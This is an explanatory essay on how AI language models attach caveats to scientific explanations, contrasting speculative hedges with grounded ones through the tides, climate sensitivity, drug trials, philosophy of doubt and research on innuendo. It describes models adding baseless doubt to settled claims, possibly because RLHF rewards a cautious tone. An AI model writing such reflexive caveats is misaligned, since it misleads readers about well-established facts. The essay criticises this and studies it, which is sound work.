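# When speculative caveats in AI-written explanations mislead rather than inform

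## Hedges, caveats and settled claims

A caveat is a clause or sentence that limits a claim or states how it could be wrong. People attach caveats when they explain science, and so do AI language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Some caveats describe a real limit of the evidence, such as a small trial or a result that holds only for adults. Others suggest that a finding might be wrong without giving any reason to think so. Someone who already knows the subject can usually tell the two kinds apart, but someone who asked the model in order to learn the subject often can't, and may come away less sure of a well-established fact than the evidence warrants.

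Linguists, science communication researchers and computer scientists have all studied parts of this problem using overlapping vocabularies, so it helps to define the terms first.

### Words and sentences that weaken a claim

A hedge is wording that weakens the speaker's commitment to a claim, such as "may", "possibly" or "some evidence suggests". The linguist George Lakoff coined the term for expressions that make things fuzzier. *Intuition-Talk*, a paper on how philosophers write, separates hedges on a claim's standing ("it seems that") from hedges on its content ("sort of", "approximately"). "The Sun is approximately 150 million kilometres away" commits the writer fully to a rounded number, while "It seems that the Sun is 150 million kilometres away" suggests that astronomers could be wrong. Only hedges on a claim's standing raise the doubt at issue here.

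Whether a word is a hedge depends on its context. For *"We find that…" changing patterns of epistemic positioning in research writing*, Yang and Guo (2025) searched 240 research articles for more than 200 expressions of doubt or certainty, then read every hit in context. They counted "could" as a hedge where it expressed a tentative possibility (a result "could" be due to something) and excluded it where it meant ability (a model "could not" predict something).

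Yang and Guo's counts also show how much of hedging is convention. Between 1960 and 2020, the rate of hedges fell by 37% to 40% in each of the four fields they studied. In physics, it fell from about 118 per 10,000 words to about 71. Physicists probably didn't become that much surer of their results, and Yang and Guo attribute the change to a preference for a more objective, data-based style. The counts come from articles that people wrote for their colleagues, so they don't measure the rate in AI text. But in any text, the number of hedges is a poor measure of how doubtful the claims are.

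Writers can also express doubt in a whole sentence. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* (Gretton and Mastroianni, 2025) uses "lexical hedging" for single words and phrases like "might", and "discourse-based hedging" for acknowledging a limitation, such as a small sample that makes a result less reliable. The division goes back to the linguist Ken Hyland. *Recognizing speculative language in biomedical research articles*, which builds on Hyland's work, lists the lexical forms by word class: modal verbs ("may" and "might" are the strongest signs), verbs like "suggest" and "appear", and adjectives, adverbs and nouns of likelihood. In the longer forms, writers usually point to limiting experimental conditions, refer to a particular model or theory, or admit that little is known.

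Discourse-based hedging is what most people would call adding a caveat. A caveat need not contain a hedge. "The study followed only 40 people" states a fact, and it limits the conclusion more usefully than "possibly" would. A program that only searches for words like "may" will therefore miss many caveats. A hedge alone is not a caveat either, because a phrase like "this may reduce pain" doesn't explain why the claim is uncertain.

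### What the doubt is about

Gustafson and Rice (2020), in *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication*, sorted 68 experiments on science communication by the sort of uncertainty each one presented to its participants. Three of their categories, which Gretton and Mastroianni also use, cover most of what scientists and journalists write:

- **A known gap in knowledge** ("deficient uncertainty"). Nobody has done the research, or nobody can. News stories often express this by noting that much remains unknown.
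- **Disagreement** ("consensus uncertainty"). Experts differ, or the studies point in different directions.
- **Numerical imprecision** ("technical uncertainty"). The answer is a range such as 7–15 cm, a probability such as 65%, or an estimate with a margin of error.

The categories matter in practice because readers respond to them differently. They also all describe the state of knowledge in a field. A language model brings in a further doubt, about its own answer. Asked for the date of a minor treaty, a model may give one year on the first try and another on the second, even though any historian could look the date up. The reverse happens too: a model can give the same confident answer every time to a question that researchers consider wide open. (Human writers can also be unsure of facts that others know, of course, but they can check before they publish.)

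The word "may" doesn't distinguish any of this. Take the sentence "This drug may shorten the illness", about an imaginary drug. The fuller version could be any of these:

- Nobody has tested the drug in people over 65, and the person asking is 70.
- Two large trials found a benefit and two others found none.
- The best estimate is that the illness ends a day sooner, with a range from no change to two days.
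- The trials gave a clear answer, but the model can't reliably reproduce it.

A reader who sees only "may" in an explanation can't tell whether the question is still open or has a settled answer that the explanation left out. If there is a settled answer, the reader should look it up elsewhere, but otherwise a search will only turn up the same uncertainty.

A hedge can also be ambiguous between doubt about a fact and doubt about the evidence for it. van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2019), in *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, call these direct and indirect uncertainty. In a criminal trial, the probability that the accused is guilty expresses direct uncertainty, while questions about the forensic expert's competence or data concern the quality of the evidence. Communicators generally express indirect uncertainty as a list of caveats. Mixing the two up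 causes confusion. The International Agency for Research on Cancer classes some substances as "probably carcinogenic to humans", which van der Bles and colleagues think is closer to a grade for the evidence than to the statement of odds it sounds like. The agency puts processed meat and cigarettes in the same top category because it judges the evidence for a link to cancer to be equally good for both, regardless of the size of the risk.

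### Settled claims

A claim is settled if, as worded, independent lines of evidence support it and specialists no longer dispute it. The exact wording can determine whether a claim meets this definition, as climate science illustrates.

*Summary for Policymakers* (2021), by Allan, Arias and colleagues for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, calls it unequivocal that human influence has warmed the atmosphere, ocean and land. It gives no probability or range for that claim. It does give ranges for equilibrium climate sensitivity, the warming that eventually follows from a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air. Allan and colleagues judge it "likely" (in IPCC usage, a probability of at least 66%) that the figure lies between 2.5°C and 4°C, and "very likely" that it lies between 2°C and 5°C, with 3°C as their best estimate.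 The previous assessment had a wider likely range, 1.5°C to 4.5°C, and no best estimate. *Emergent constraints on climate sensitivity and recent record-breaking warm years* (2026) still describes climate sensitivity as a significant source of uncertainty in projections.

The claim "humans are warming the climate" is settled, while "doubling carbon dioxide warms the planet by 3°C" is an estimate. Uncertainty about the number doesn't make the cause uncertain, because every value in the range is well above zero. The US National Academies' *Effects of Human-Caused Greenhouse Gas Emissions on U.S. Climate, Health, and Welfare* (2025) likewise reports that all climate models project more warming as greenhouse gases rise, whatever sensitivity they assume, and that basic physics leads to the same conclusion. It also describes independent lines of evidence. Longer and better observations confirm the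 warming, and no known natural driver, such as the Sun or volcanoes, can explain it.

*Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster, Walsh and colleagues, 2026) puts human-caused warming at 1.24°C for the decade 2016–2025 compared with 1850–1900, with a range of 1.0°C to 1.5°C. Including that range in an explanation informs readers about how uncertain the amount is. Citing it as grounds for doubting that humans are responsible misleads them, because even the low end of the range is 1.0°C of human-caused warming.

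Fairly small changes of wording can matter. Carbon Brief's *IPCC*, a comparison of the 2021 summary with its predecessor, treats the headline on human influence as perhaps the most prominent change between them. The earlier summary called it "extremely likely" (a probability of 95% or more) that human influence was the dominant cause of warming since the mid-20th century. The change to "unequivocal" in 2021 reflects both stronger evidence and a different claim, since "has warmed" is easier to establish than "has been the dominant cause of". Allan and colleagues still write "very likely" for a narrower statement, that greenhouse gases were the main driver of warming in the lower atmosphere since 1979. Whether "climate change" is settled therefore depends on the specific claim being made.

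### The tides, written three ways

A less contested example is easier to work with. The Moon's gravity is the main cause of the ocean tides. Isaac Newton explained tides by the gravity of the Moon and Sun in 1687, and the arithmetic behind the word "main" is short. According to the US ocean and weather agency, NOAA, the Sun is 27 million times as massive as the Moon but 390 times as far away. Tidal force grows in proportion to mass and shrinks with the cube of distance, which gives

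$$\frac{\text{Sun's tidal force}}{\text{Moon's tidal force}} \approx \frac{27{,}000{,}000}{390^3} \approx \frac{27}{59} \approx 0.46$$

It is settled that the Moon is the main cause of tides, but calling it the only cause is false because the Sun also has an effect, a bit less than half the Moon's.

Here is a plain explanation of the sort that a model might give, composed for illustration:

> The Moon's gravity is the main cause of the ocean tides. It pulls harder on the near side of the Earth than on the far side, and the difference stretches the oceans into two bulges. As the Earth turns, most coasts pass through both bulges and have two high tides a day. The Sun has a similar effect, about half as strong.

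The second version is the same paragraph with one sentence added at the end:

> The shape of the coastline makes local tides differ from this simple picture.

The third version has a different final sentence:

> The full explanation may be more complex than current theory suggests.

The coastline sentence is a grounded caveat because it has a specific reason behind it that bears on the claim and that a reader could check. According to NOAA, tides exceed 15 metres in the funnel-shaped Bay of Fundy in Nova Scotia but are typically a metre or less at mid-ocean islands, and parts of some inland bays, such as Laguna Madre in Texas, count as non-tidal even though they open to the sea. The caveat casts no doubt on the Moon's role, but anyone planning a day at the beach can learn from it that the two-bulge picture won't predict the height of the water there and that a local tide table will.

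The sentence about current theory is a speculative caveat, meaning that it suggests doubt about a claim when no specific reason for doubt is stated or available. It doesn't identify a gap in tidal theory or any dissenting oceanographers, and it gives no number. It might reflect the model's uncertainty about its own answer, but then the wording is wrong, because it attributes the uncertainty to the theory. Van der Bles and colleagues rank the ways of expressing direct uncertainty by precision, from a full probability distribution in first place to an outright denial of uncertainty in ninth. Bare statements that one could be wrong, or that uncertainty exists, come seventh, below ranges, words like "probably" and lists of possible answers.

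One could defend the sentence by pointing out that tides are complicated, since coastlines, wind, air pressure and spring river flow all alter them. But oceanographers already account for these effects within current theory, and the sentence suggests something beyond it. One could also argue that all science is provisional. Gustafson and Rice call this "scientific uncertainty": the inescapable possibility that future research will change even the best-supported findings in ways nobody can foresee. This is reasonable to believe about science in general, but it applies equally to the claim that blood circulates or that the Earth orbits the Sun, so a reader learns nothing about tides from it.

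### Where a model's caveats come from

Developers train a language model in stages. In the first, called pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next word or piece of a word in an enormous body of text, and the training procedure adjusts billions of internal numbers to improve its predictions. The model learns most styles of writing this way, including the hedged style of research articles. Developers then usually train it on examples of good answers, so that it responds to a question instead of merely continuing the text. After that comes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains the model towards answers that people rate highly. In the standard version, people pick the answer they prefer from two or more that the model produced for the same question. Developers use many such choices to train a second model, the reward model, to give each answer a score that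 predicts how much people would like it. They then adjust the language model over many rounds to produce higher-scoring answers. The score is for the answer as a whole. If raters like a cautious tone and don't check whether the caution has a basis, the coastline sentence and the sentence about current theory could add equally to the score.

A caveat in an AI-written explanation may make the reader's belief more accurate, or it may only make the reader less sure. Determining when each happens requires evidence on how readers interpret caveats, how often models write speculative ones, and whether any measurement can distinguish these from grounded ones. The evidence on readers mostly concerns news stories and official statements, where readers can usually see which scientist or institution is expressing the doubt. A chatbot's answer often has no such source behind it, so the results apply only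 partly to AI text.

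## What makes a caveat grounded

The two caveats on the tides are easy to sort because they are extreme cases. Many others fall somewhere between them, and to judge those it helps to split the definition of a grounded caveat into conditions that one can check separately. A caveat on a claim is grounded if it is all of the following:

- specific: it names what could be wrong with the claim, or where the claim stops holding
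- supported: some evidence or known mechanism makes that possibility a live one
- consequential: the possibility would change what the reader should believe or do

The coastline sentence meets all three conditions because it names a cause, oceanographers understand that cause, and the sentence gives the reader a reason to consult a tide table. The sentence about current theory isn't specific, so nobody can check the other two conditions. Readers can't look for evidence of a complication, or plan around it, without knowing what it is.

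A caveat can also fail on just one condition. "An undiscovered planet may cause part of the tides" is specific and would matter a lot, but nothing supports it. "The Moon is moving away from the Earth, so the tides are getting weaker" is specific and true, but it has almost no consequences for anyone alive. The Moon recedes by about 3.8 cm a year, and tidal force shrinks with the cube of distance, so the force weakens by about three parts in a hundred million in a century. The same caveat would be worth including in an explanation of the tides 500 million years ago. Whether a caveat is consequential depends on what the reader wants to know, and support comes in degrees, so people applying the test will sometimes disagree.

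### Why a doubt needs a reason

The idea that doubt needs a reason comes from philosophers arguing about scepticism, the view that people know little or nothing. René Descartes had proposed to begin philosophy by doubting everything. The American philosopher Charles Peirce replied in *Some Consequences of Four Incapacities* (1868) that nobody can really do this, and that people who try are only pretending. Someone studying a subject may come to doubt what they used to believe, but then they have "a positive reason for it". Peirce pointed out elsewhere that turning a statement into a question doesn't supply such a reason, and he thought all discussion was idle without "a real and living doubt".

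Peirce's 1868 essay also contains a good model of a grounded caveat. A doctor bleeds a man in a state of collapse from cholera, and the man recovers by the next morning. Peirce considers it fair to infer that bleeding tends to cure cholera, if one knows nothing else about the matter. He then supposes that cholera patients often recover suddenly, and that the doctor knew of a hundred other trials of bleeding and never reported the results. With those two facts, the inference no longer holds. Both point to a specific fault in the evidence that other doctors could investigate, and anyone who learned of them would have much less reason to bleed the next patient. The caveat "medicine is complicated" would give doctors nothing specific to investigate and no reason to treat the next patient differently.

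J. L. Austin argued in *Other Minds* (1946) that a critic who says evidence isn't enough must have some "more or less definite lack" in mind. Suppose a birdwatcher identifies a goldfinch by its red head. A critic can fairly object that woodpeckers have red heads too, and the birdwatcher can then check the markings around the eye. Austin thought it silly to keep repeating that the evidence isn't enough without having such a lack in mind. In his view, evidence is enough when it excludes the competing descriptions that matter for present purposes. It needn't show that the bird isn't stuffed unless there is some reason to think it might be.

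Austin was especially suspicious of philosophers who ask "Is it a real table?" without saying how a table could fail to be real. He compared them to a conjurer who asks an audience member to confirm that a hat is perfectly ordinary. The volunteer uneasily agrees, with "not the least idea what to guard against". A reader of the sentence about current theory is in much the same position.

The condition that a caveat be consequential owes most to Wittgenstein's *On Certainty* (1969). Wittgenstein calls the supposition that he might once have been on the Moon without knowing it idle, because nothing would follow from it and it would explain nothing. He also imagines people who are never quite certain of such things, and who say only that water over a fire will very probably boil. He asks how their lives would differ from ours, and suggests that perhaps they just talk rather more about certain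 things. This resembles reflexive hedging, which is hedging by habit at much the same rate whether or not the claim is in doubt.

Under these arguments, people still have to support their claims. Wittgenstein also insists that anyone who claims to know something must show that they were in a position to know it. Peirce considers a new theory on probation until the scientists in the field agree, and thinks its author should start to doubt it if disciplined and candid colleagues examine it and refuse to accept it. So serious expert disagreement is itself a reason for doubt, and "nobody has tested this yet" is a specific enough reason to doubt a new claim. The doubter needs a further reason only once there is good evidence for the claim.

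### Whether mentioning a doubt makes it relevant

In *Elusive knowledge*, David Lewis (1996) defended a view that seems to conflict with all this. On his definition, a person knows something if their evidence eliminates every possibility in which it is false, except those that the people discussing the matter are properly ignoring. People ordinarily ignore many possibilities, such as hallucinogens in the tap water. But they can't ignore a possibility while attending to it, so once someone brings it up it becomes relevant, however far-fetched it is, and often the evidence can't eliminate it. Under this rule, which Lewis calls the Rule of Attention, a student can know that the Moon causes the tides, lose that knowledge when a philosopher brings up an elaborate hoax by astronomers, and regain it once everyone is ignoring the hoax again.

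Lewis's examples suggest that a caveat needs support from a fact that makes the doubt more credible, even if mentioning the doubt is enough to make it relevant. He thinks that jurors in a murder trial may properly ignore the possibility that a marvellously well-trained dog fired the fatal shot, even though a mistake would be disastrous. They could no longer ignore it if the world's greatest dog trainer had been the victim's mortal enemy, because that would give them a reason to find the dog hypothesis slightly more credible.

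Lewis also remarks that how strongly jurors should believe the accused is guilty matters more than whether they can truly be said to know it. The Rule of Attention affects only what counts as knowledge. Mentioning the dog gives the jurors no new evidence, so it shouldn't change how likely they think the accused is to be guilty. Similarly, a reader has no reason to be less confident that the Moon causes the tides just because a model mentions that the theory could be incomplete.

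Fallibilists, who think a person can know something despite some remaining possibility of error, would reject the rule altogether. They would say that attention alone can't make a far-fetched possibility relevant. Lewis anticipates this reply and concedes that the dispute ends in a standoff, but the practical problem exists whichever side is right. Lewis describes a conversation in which somebody suspects the butler because of a criminal record, which turns out to be the previous butler's. Everyone would then prefer to drop the subject, and they soon do. Someone reading a chatbot's answer alone may never learn that a suggestion was baseless unless they think to ask.

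### "Studies have not ruled it out"

Some speculative caveats look specific but could be written about any drug and any harm. "Studies have not ruled out that this drug causes hearing loss" is one example. (A US health agency adopted similar wording about vaccines and autism in 2025.) The sentence is probably true whichever drug and harm it names, because a finite set of studies can limit how large an effect could be but can't exclude every effect, however small.

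Take an imaginary drug and a trial that assigns people at random to take it or not. Over the next year, 1% of each group develop hearing loss. The best estimate of the drug's effect is zero, but chance could have hidden a small effect in either direction. With $n$ people in each group and the same rate $p$ in both, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in risk is roughly

$$0 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{n}}$$

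(If researchers ran the trial many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true difference.) The result depends heavily on the size of the trial:

| People in each group | Largest increase in risk within the interval |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | about 9 extra cases per 1,000 people |
| 100,000 | about 9 extra cases per 10,000 people |
| 10,000,000 | about 9 extra cases per 100,000 people |

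A trial with a hundred times as many people gives an interval a tenth as wide, but the width never reaches zero, so "Studies have not ruled it out" is true in every row. Yet the smallest trial is consistent with the drug nearly doubling the risk, from 10 cases per 1,000 people to 19, while the largest rules out a relative increase of 1% or more.

For the middle trial, an informative version would be something like this:

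> In a trial of 200,000 people, those who took the drug were no more likely to lose their hearing than those who didn't. The trial could have missed an increase of up to about 9 cases per 10,000 people.

Readers can judge whether a risk of up to 9 in 10,000 is acceptable, and someone with a serious illness might tolerate more risk than someone with a mild headache. A regulator might note that this would mean up to 90,000 people if 100 million took the drug. The interval is symmetrical around zero, so the trial also hasn't ruled out that the drug prevents up to 9 cases per 10,000. Someone who mentions only the possible harm has picked a direction that the data don't favour.

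However, the interval accounts only for chance. Suppose the trial excluded people with kidney disease, whose bodies clear the drug slowly. Their risk could be well above the upper limit, so a caveat about them would be grounded. A warning that the smallest trial could have missed a near doubling of the risk would also be grounded. In both cases the writer can explain what the studies could have missed and why, whereas "not ruled out" leaves the reader to guess.

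### Settled theories have fallen before

A defender of general caveats can point out that scientists have been wrong before, even about theories that had worked well for decades. Laudan (1981) makes the best-known case for this in *A Confutation of Convergent Realism*. Physicists once explained the attraction between oppositely charged bodies by an electrical fluid that collected on their surfaces, and chemists explained burning by a substance called phlogiston. Both theories were successful in Laudan's sense, because they explained a broad range of things and led to predictions that came true, but neither the fluid nor phlogiston exists. Laudan also describes a theory with the opposite history, Alfred Wegener's theory of moving continents, which was strikingly unsuccessful for some thirty years and then, after major modifications, became the geological orthodoxy of the 1960s and 1970s.

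Laudan was arguing against the view that the success of science shows its theories to be approximately true. Other philosophers have used such cases to argue more broadly that most current theories will probably turn out to be false, because most past ones did. This argument is called the pessimistic induction. If it is right, "this may turn out to be wrong" is a fair warning to attach to anything.

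In *The History of Science as a Graveyard of Theories*, Mizrahi disputes the premise that most past theories failed. Laudan's list of twelve abandoned theories wasn't a random sample, and according to Fahrbach, whom Mizrahi cites, scientists abandoned all twelve more than 100 years ago, when only about 5% of all scientific work to date had been done. Mizrahi instead randomly sampled 40 entries from 1,046 search results in three Oxford reference works on chemistry, physics and the history of science. He classed 32 as still accepted, 5 as debated (superstrings, for instance) and 3 as abandoned (the ether, absolute space and epigenesis).

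This is weaker evidence than it looks. Two of the three books are dictionaries of current science, which mostly list what scientists still use, and a pessimist expects what is accepted now to be abandoned later. Some of the entries, like "oxidation" and "molecule", were never very likely to be abandoned. The sample does count against the idea that the history of science consists mostly of abandoned theories, but it can't show that current theories will last.

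Suppose, then, that the pessimist is right and the general caveat is always true. Probability theory makes precise the earlier reply that a caveat true of every claim says nothing about this one. Let $F$ mean that the claim is false, $T$ that it is true, and $C$ that the writer attached the caveat:

$$\frac{P(F\mid C)}{P(T\mid C)}=\frac{P(C\mid F)}{P(C\mid T)}\times\frac{P(F)}{P(T)}$$

If the writer attaches the caveat to everything, it is equally likely to appear on false claims and true ones. The middle fraction is then 1, and the reader should be exactly as confident as before. Wittgenstein reached the same conclusion. He imagines someone saying that the English name of a colour is certainly "green", unless of course this is a slip of the tongue. He thinks the clause is senseless, as shown by the fact that one would have to add it to everything anyone says.

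In practice, writers don't add the general caveat everywhere. An explanation that casts doubt on the theory of the tides will often state without qualification that the Earth turns once a day. A reader could reasonably but wrongly conclude that the theory of the tides is the more doubtful of the two. So a general caveat is uninformative if the writer adds it to everything, and misleading if the writer adds it to only some settled claims for no reason.

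The objection is still partly right. A reader who thinks that scientists never make mistakes would learn something from a general caveat, but the lesson would be about science as a whole, so stating it once in an introduction would be enough. Track records also differ between kinds of claim. If half of the small studies in a field fail when other researchers repeat them, that is a specific, supported reason to be careful with a new small study from that field. This is still an argument from past failures, but it applies to a much narrower class of claims.

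A more serious difficulty is that the test misses errors nobody can name yet. In 1850 no physicist could have described how Newton's theory of gravity would fail, so a test that requires a named possibility would have missed the problem. But a general caveat wouldn't have helped readers much either, because it would have applied equally to the theories that later failed and the ones that survived, and it wouldn't have pointed towards relativity. Careful wording of the claim itself helped readers more. For example, "The Moon's gravity is the main cause of the tides" was still true after Einstein's theory replaced Newton's.

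Around 1950, Wittgenstein wrote that it was certain that no one had ever been on the Moon, because "our whole system of physics forbids us to believe it". The claim was true when he wrote it, but he overstated the grounds for it. By the first Moon landing in 1969, engineers had solved the problems of gravity and air that he raised, and they had done so without overturning any physics. "Science may be wrong about this" would therefore have been a poor caveat, because the science was sound. He could have given a grounded caveat by noting that German V-2 rockets had already climbed above 100 km in 1944.

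### Hard cases

"Newton's theory of gravity is only an approximation" is specific and very well supported, but whether it is consequential depends on the task. Clocks on GPS satellites gain about 38 microseconds a day on clocks on the ground, an effect that relativity explains but Newton's theory doesn't. Light travels about 11 km in 38 microseconds, so a navigation system that ignored the difference would be useless within a day. In an explanation of the tides, the relativistic correction is far too small for any tide gauge to measure. A physics student might still like to know about it, but the writer should include its size, because "only an approximation" could mean an error of 50%. Laudan is sceptical of the general claim that later theories preserve earlier ones as limiting cases, but the tides example only needs the claim to hold for Newton's theory, where physicists can calculate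 the difference.

Sometimes an effect is settled while its mechanism is still in dispute. Doctors have used general anaesthetics since the 1840s, and nobody doubts that they make patients unconscious, but researchers still disagree about how. "Scientists don't fully understand how anaesthetics work" is a grounded caveat on an account of the mechanism. A nervous patient might take it to mean that they could wake up during the operation, but it isn't evidence of that. The evidence that anaesthetics work comes from millions of operations and doesn't depend on any theory of the mechanism. If researchers expected a new compound to work in people only because it blocks a certain protein in mice, however, doubt about the protein's role would also be a reason to doubt that the compound works.

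Caveats about averages can also confuse variation between people with uncertainty about the average. If a drug lowers blood pressure by 10 points on average, and patients' responses follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, a trial that measured the response of 2,500 patients would give a 95% confidence interval for the average of about 9.6 to 10.4 points. The average is known precisely, yet about one patient in six gets no reduction. "The drug may not work" makes this variation sound like doubt about the trial. "Results may vary" is accurate but too vague to act on. "About one patient in six gets no benefit, so have your blood pressure checked again after a month" would be much more useful to a patient.

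A caveat can also be true, specific and useful but placed so that it seems to attack the main claim. Here is the beginning of the tides explanation with the facts about coastlines moved up:

> The Moon's gravity is the main cause of ocean tides. However, tides on many coasts do not match what this explanation predicts, and some inland bays have almost no tide.

Both sentences are accurate, but the "however" and the position make the facts about local heights look like evidence against the Moon's role, when they only concern how high the water will rise. Wittgenstein discusses true remarks that are out of place. He imagines suddenly telling a friend he is talking to that he knew all along who the friend was, and compares this to saying "Good morning" in the middle of a conversation. The friend would wonder what had prompted the remark. Anyone applying the three conditions therefore has to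 work out which claim the reader will connect the caveat to, and a writer can often make the connection explicit. "The Moon is the main cause of the tides, and the shape of the coast strongly affects how high they rise" gives the same information about coastlines without casting doubt on the Moon's role.

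## What a reader infers from a caveat

A beginner who reads that "the full explanation may be more complex than current theory suggests" has to guess why the writer included the sentence. The argument that speculative caveats mislead people is mostly about that guess:

1. Readers assume that a writer who mentions a doubt has a reason for it.
2. A speculative caveat has no such reason behind it.
3. Readers can't tell whether the caveat in front of them is speculative or grounded.
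4. So they lower their confidence in a claim that is true.

Each step needs its own evidence. Researchers can test whether readers assume a caveat has a reason behind it by keeping the words the same and varying what readers know about the speaker's grounds. Whether a reason exists depends on the subject, so somebody has to check the literature. To find out whether readers can tell caveats that have a reason from those that don't, researchers would have to show people both kinds and ask them to sort them. Measuring the loss of confidence requires a comparison group who read the same text without the caveat.

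### Why people assume there is a reason

The philosopher Paul Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, gave the standard account of how people communicate more than their words literally mean. In one of his examples, someone asks how a mutual friend is getting on in a job at a bank, and hears that he is doing quite well, likes his colleagues, and "hasn't been to prison yet". The listener will wonder why prison came up, and may conclude that the friend is easily tempted or that his colleagues are treacherous, though the speaker said neither. Grice called this kind of suggestion a conversational implicature.

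Implicatures arise because listeners expect speakers to cooperate. Grice described these expectations as maxims: give as much information as the conversation needs and no more (quantity), say only what you believe and have evidence for (quality), be relevant (relation) and be clear (manner). Saying that a bank clerk has stayed out of prison is relevant only if prison was a real possibility, since nearly every clerk has. Similarly, a reader who expects an explanation of the tides to contain only what is needed will take a sentence about the limits of current theory to mean that the theory has a limit worth knowing about. Grice wasn't sure that saying too much breaks a rule, since it may only waste time, but he noted that it can mislead hearers who think the extra information has a point.

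A reader who sees "the Moon may cause the tides" can infer that the writer lacked the evidence to say "the Moon causes the tides", because a cooperative writer with that evidence would have made the more informative statement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* entry discusses a speaker whose guarded remark about seeing something red suggests a reason to doubt it. The speaker can cancel this suggestion by adding that they don't mean to imply any such reason. A model could do the same, and mislead hardly anyone, by writing "The full explanation may be more complex than current theory suggests, but I have no particular reason to think so", although most editors would delete that sentence.

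Swann, Giuliano and Wegner (1982), in *Where Leading Questions Can Lead*, tested whether people do infer a reason. Male students heard a taped interview between two women and rated how extroverted the interviewee was, from 1 to 7. The interviewer's questions presupposed either an extrovert (what would she do to liven up a party?) or an introvert (when had she felt left out of a group?). Students who heard only the questions gave the interviewee an average of 4.98 after the extrovert questions and 3.77 after the introvert ones, compared with 4.40 from students who heard no interview. Those who heard only the questions could tell that the questions were biased, but the more biased they thought the questions were, the more extreme their ratings.

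In a second experiment, Swann and colleagues told some of the students that the interviewer had never met the woman and had drawn the questions at random from a fishbowl. Among students who heard only the questions, the effect vanished, with average ratings of 4.10 after the extrovert questions and 4.12 after the introvert ones. Students who heard nothing about a fishbowl gave average ratings of 5.05 and 3.74. The questions were the same in both cases, so the difference must come from what students believed about why the interviewer asked them. Yet 59 of the 99 students who heard nothing about a fishbowl said that the interviewer knew nothing about the woman beforehand.

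Newspaper readers make similar inferences. Swann and colleagues cite an earlier study of innuendo by Wegner and others, in which people formed impressions of strangers from headlines that were accusations, questions about whether the accusations were true, denials, or neutral statements. The questions left nearly as bad an impression as the accusations. Denials left a better impression than either, but still a worse one than neutral headlines.

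Innuendo also raises belief in claims that readers already reject. Wyer (2005), in *Belief Formation, Organization, and Change*, describes an experiment by Gruenfeld and Wyer in which some headlines denied that US senators belonged to the Ku Klux Klan. Reading the denial raised belief in the claim about as much as reading that it was true. Wyer's explanation, which is close to Grice's, is that readers expect news to tell them something new, so they wondered why anyone would deny the claim and guessed that it might have some truth to it. A later study of 24 newspaper statements, *Diana Was Not Involved in the 9/11 Terrorist Attacks! Or Was She?*, also found effects that depended on how informative the statements were. *Innuendo and pointing suspicion in news coverage can fuel conspiracy theories* (Lyons, Merola and Reifler, 2018), a study with around 1,000 participants, found that implication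 alone could raise belief in false claims.

All of these experiments involve an interviewer or a newspaper that could plausibly have had inside information. Readers may not treat a chatbot the same way. A model has been trained on far more scientific text than any reader has seen, so readers have good reason to think its caveats are based on relevant information. People shown AI answers to trivia questions do rely on them less when the wording is uncertain. But regular users may have noticed that chatbots add disclaimers by default, and so might treat the caveats more like the questions from the fishbowl.

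Readers also know that people hedge for reasons unrelated to the evidence, such as politeness, which Grice accepted as a further maxim. Someone who sees "consult your doctor" at the end of an answer may think of the company's legal risk before any medical problem. This is probably the best objection to the idea that readers always assume a reason for doubt, though it applies better to stock phrases than to a sentence that mentions the theory at hand.

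### Which way the words point

The wording of a caveat can affect what readers infer even when the probability it expresses stays about the same. Teigen and Brun (2003) divide expressions of probability into positive ones, such as "probable" and "possible", which draw attention to the chance that something is true or will happen, and negative ones, such as "not certain" and "doubtful", which draw attention to the chance that it isn't or won't. Researchers often test which kind a phrase is by asking people to complete a sentence. "There is a chance of a flood, because …" calls for a reason to expect one, such as heavy rain, while "It is unlikely there will be a flood, because …" calls for a reason not to. "It is not certain that the Moon causes the tides, because …" calls for a reason to doubt the Moon's role, although there is none.

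Readers also take the direction of a phrase as advice. In figures Juanchich (2024) presented, 91% of people would recommend a treatment with "a possibility" of being effective, but only 58% would recommend one with a 30–35% chance. Teigen, Juanchich and Løhre (2022), in *Combining verbal forecasts*, describe an earlier experiment in which people advised a patient to try a "possible" cure but not one whose benefit was "uncertain", although the two words corresponded to the same probability.

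Negative phrases can also suggest a dispute among experts. In *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues compared "unlikely", which the IPCC recommends for low probabilities, with "a small possibility". In one experiment, 481 UK residents gave the two phrases similar probabilities, about 24% and 19%. But when a scientist in an imaginary round-table discussion called a temperature rise "unlikely", 48% of participants thought the scientist was disagreeing with the others, compared with 22% for "a small possibility". The round table might have encouraged people to imagine an argument, so the researchers also tried newspaper headlines. Participants still thought fewer climate scientists would agree with the "unlikely" forecast. The difference was large for rising temperatures and small for falling rainfall.

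Mild doubts may also add up. Teigen and colleagues showed 597 people predictions from two analysts about whether a share price would rise. People took "not completely certain" on its own to mean a probability of about 52%, and "a chance" to mean 42%. Yet when a second analyst repeated the first one's phrase, people thought a rise was less likely if the phrase was "not completely certain" and more likely if it was "a chance". The experiment didn't test repeated caveats from one writer, but if readers treat them the same way, an explanation with a mild caveat in every paragraph could create more doubt than any single caveat would.

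Readers can reasonably infer more than a probability from the wording of a caveat. People are more likely to call a 30% chance of rain "unlikely" if it has fallen from 50%, and "a small chance" if it has risen from 10%. A listener can therefore learn something about the speaker's expectations from the phrase, as well as the probability. Gu, Honda and colleagues argue in *The rational side of decision “bias” based on verbal probabilities* that it can be rational to let a decision depend on whether a phrase emphasizes that an event may happen or that it may not. The inference goes wrong when a writer or model chooses the phrase out of habit.

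### Readers who miss or misread the hedge

An implicature can only mislead readers who notice the hedge. Norris and Phillips found that final-year school students reading popular reports of science tended to take statements as more certain than the reports had made them. Adams and colleagues asked people to rate or rank headlines by how strongly they claimed that one thing caused another. People distinguished "makes" from "can make", and both from weaker wording, but they didn't consistently distinguish "might cause" from "linked to", even though only "might cause" mentions a cause.

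Uncertainty can also disappear when people pass information on. Management-Issues' *Heard it through the grapevine* reports experiments in which people retelling a rumour left out how uncertain it was, which could lead people to act as if the rumour were true.

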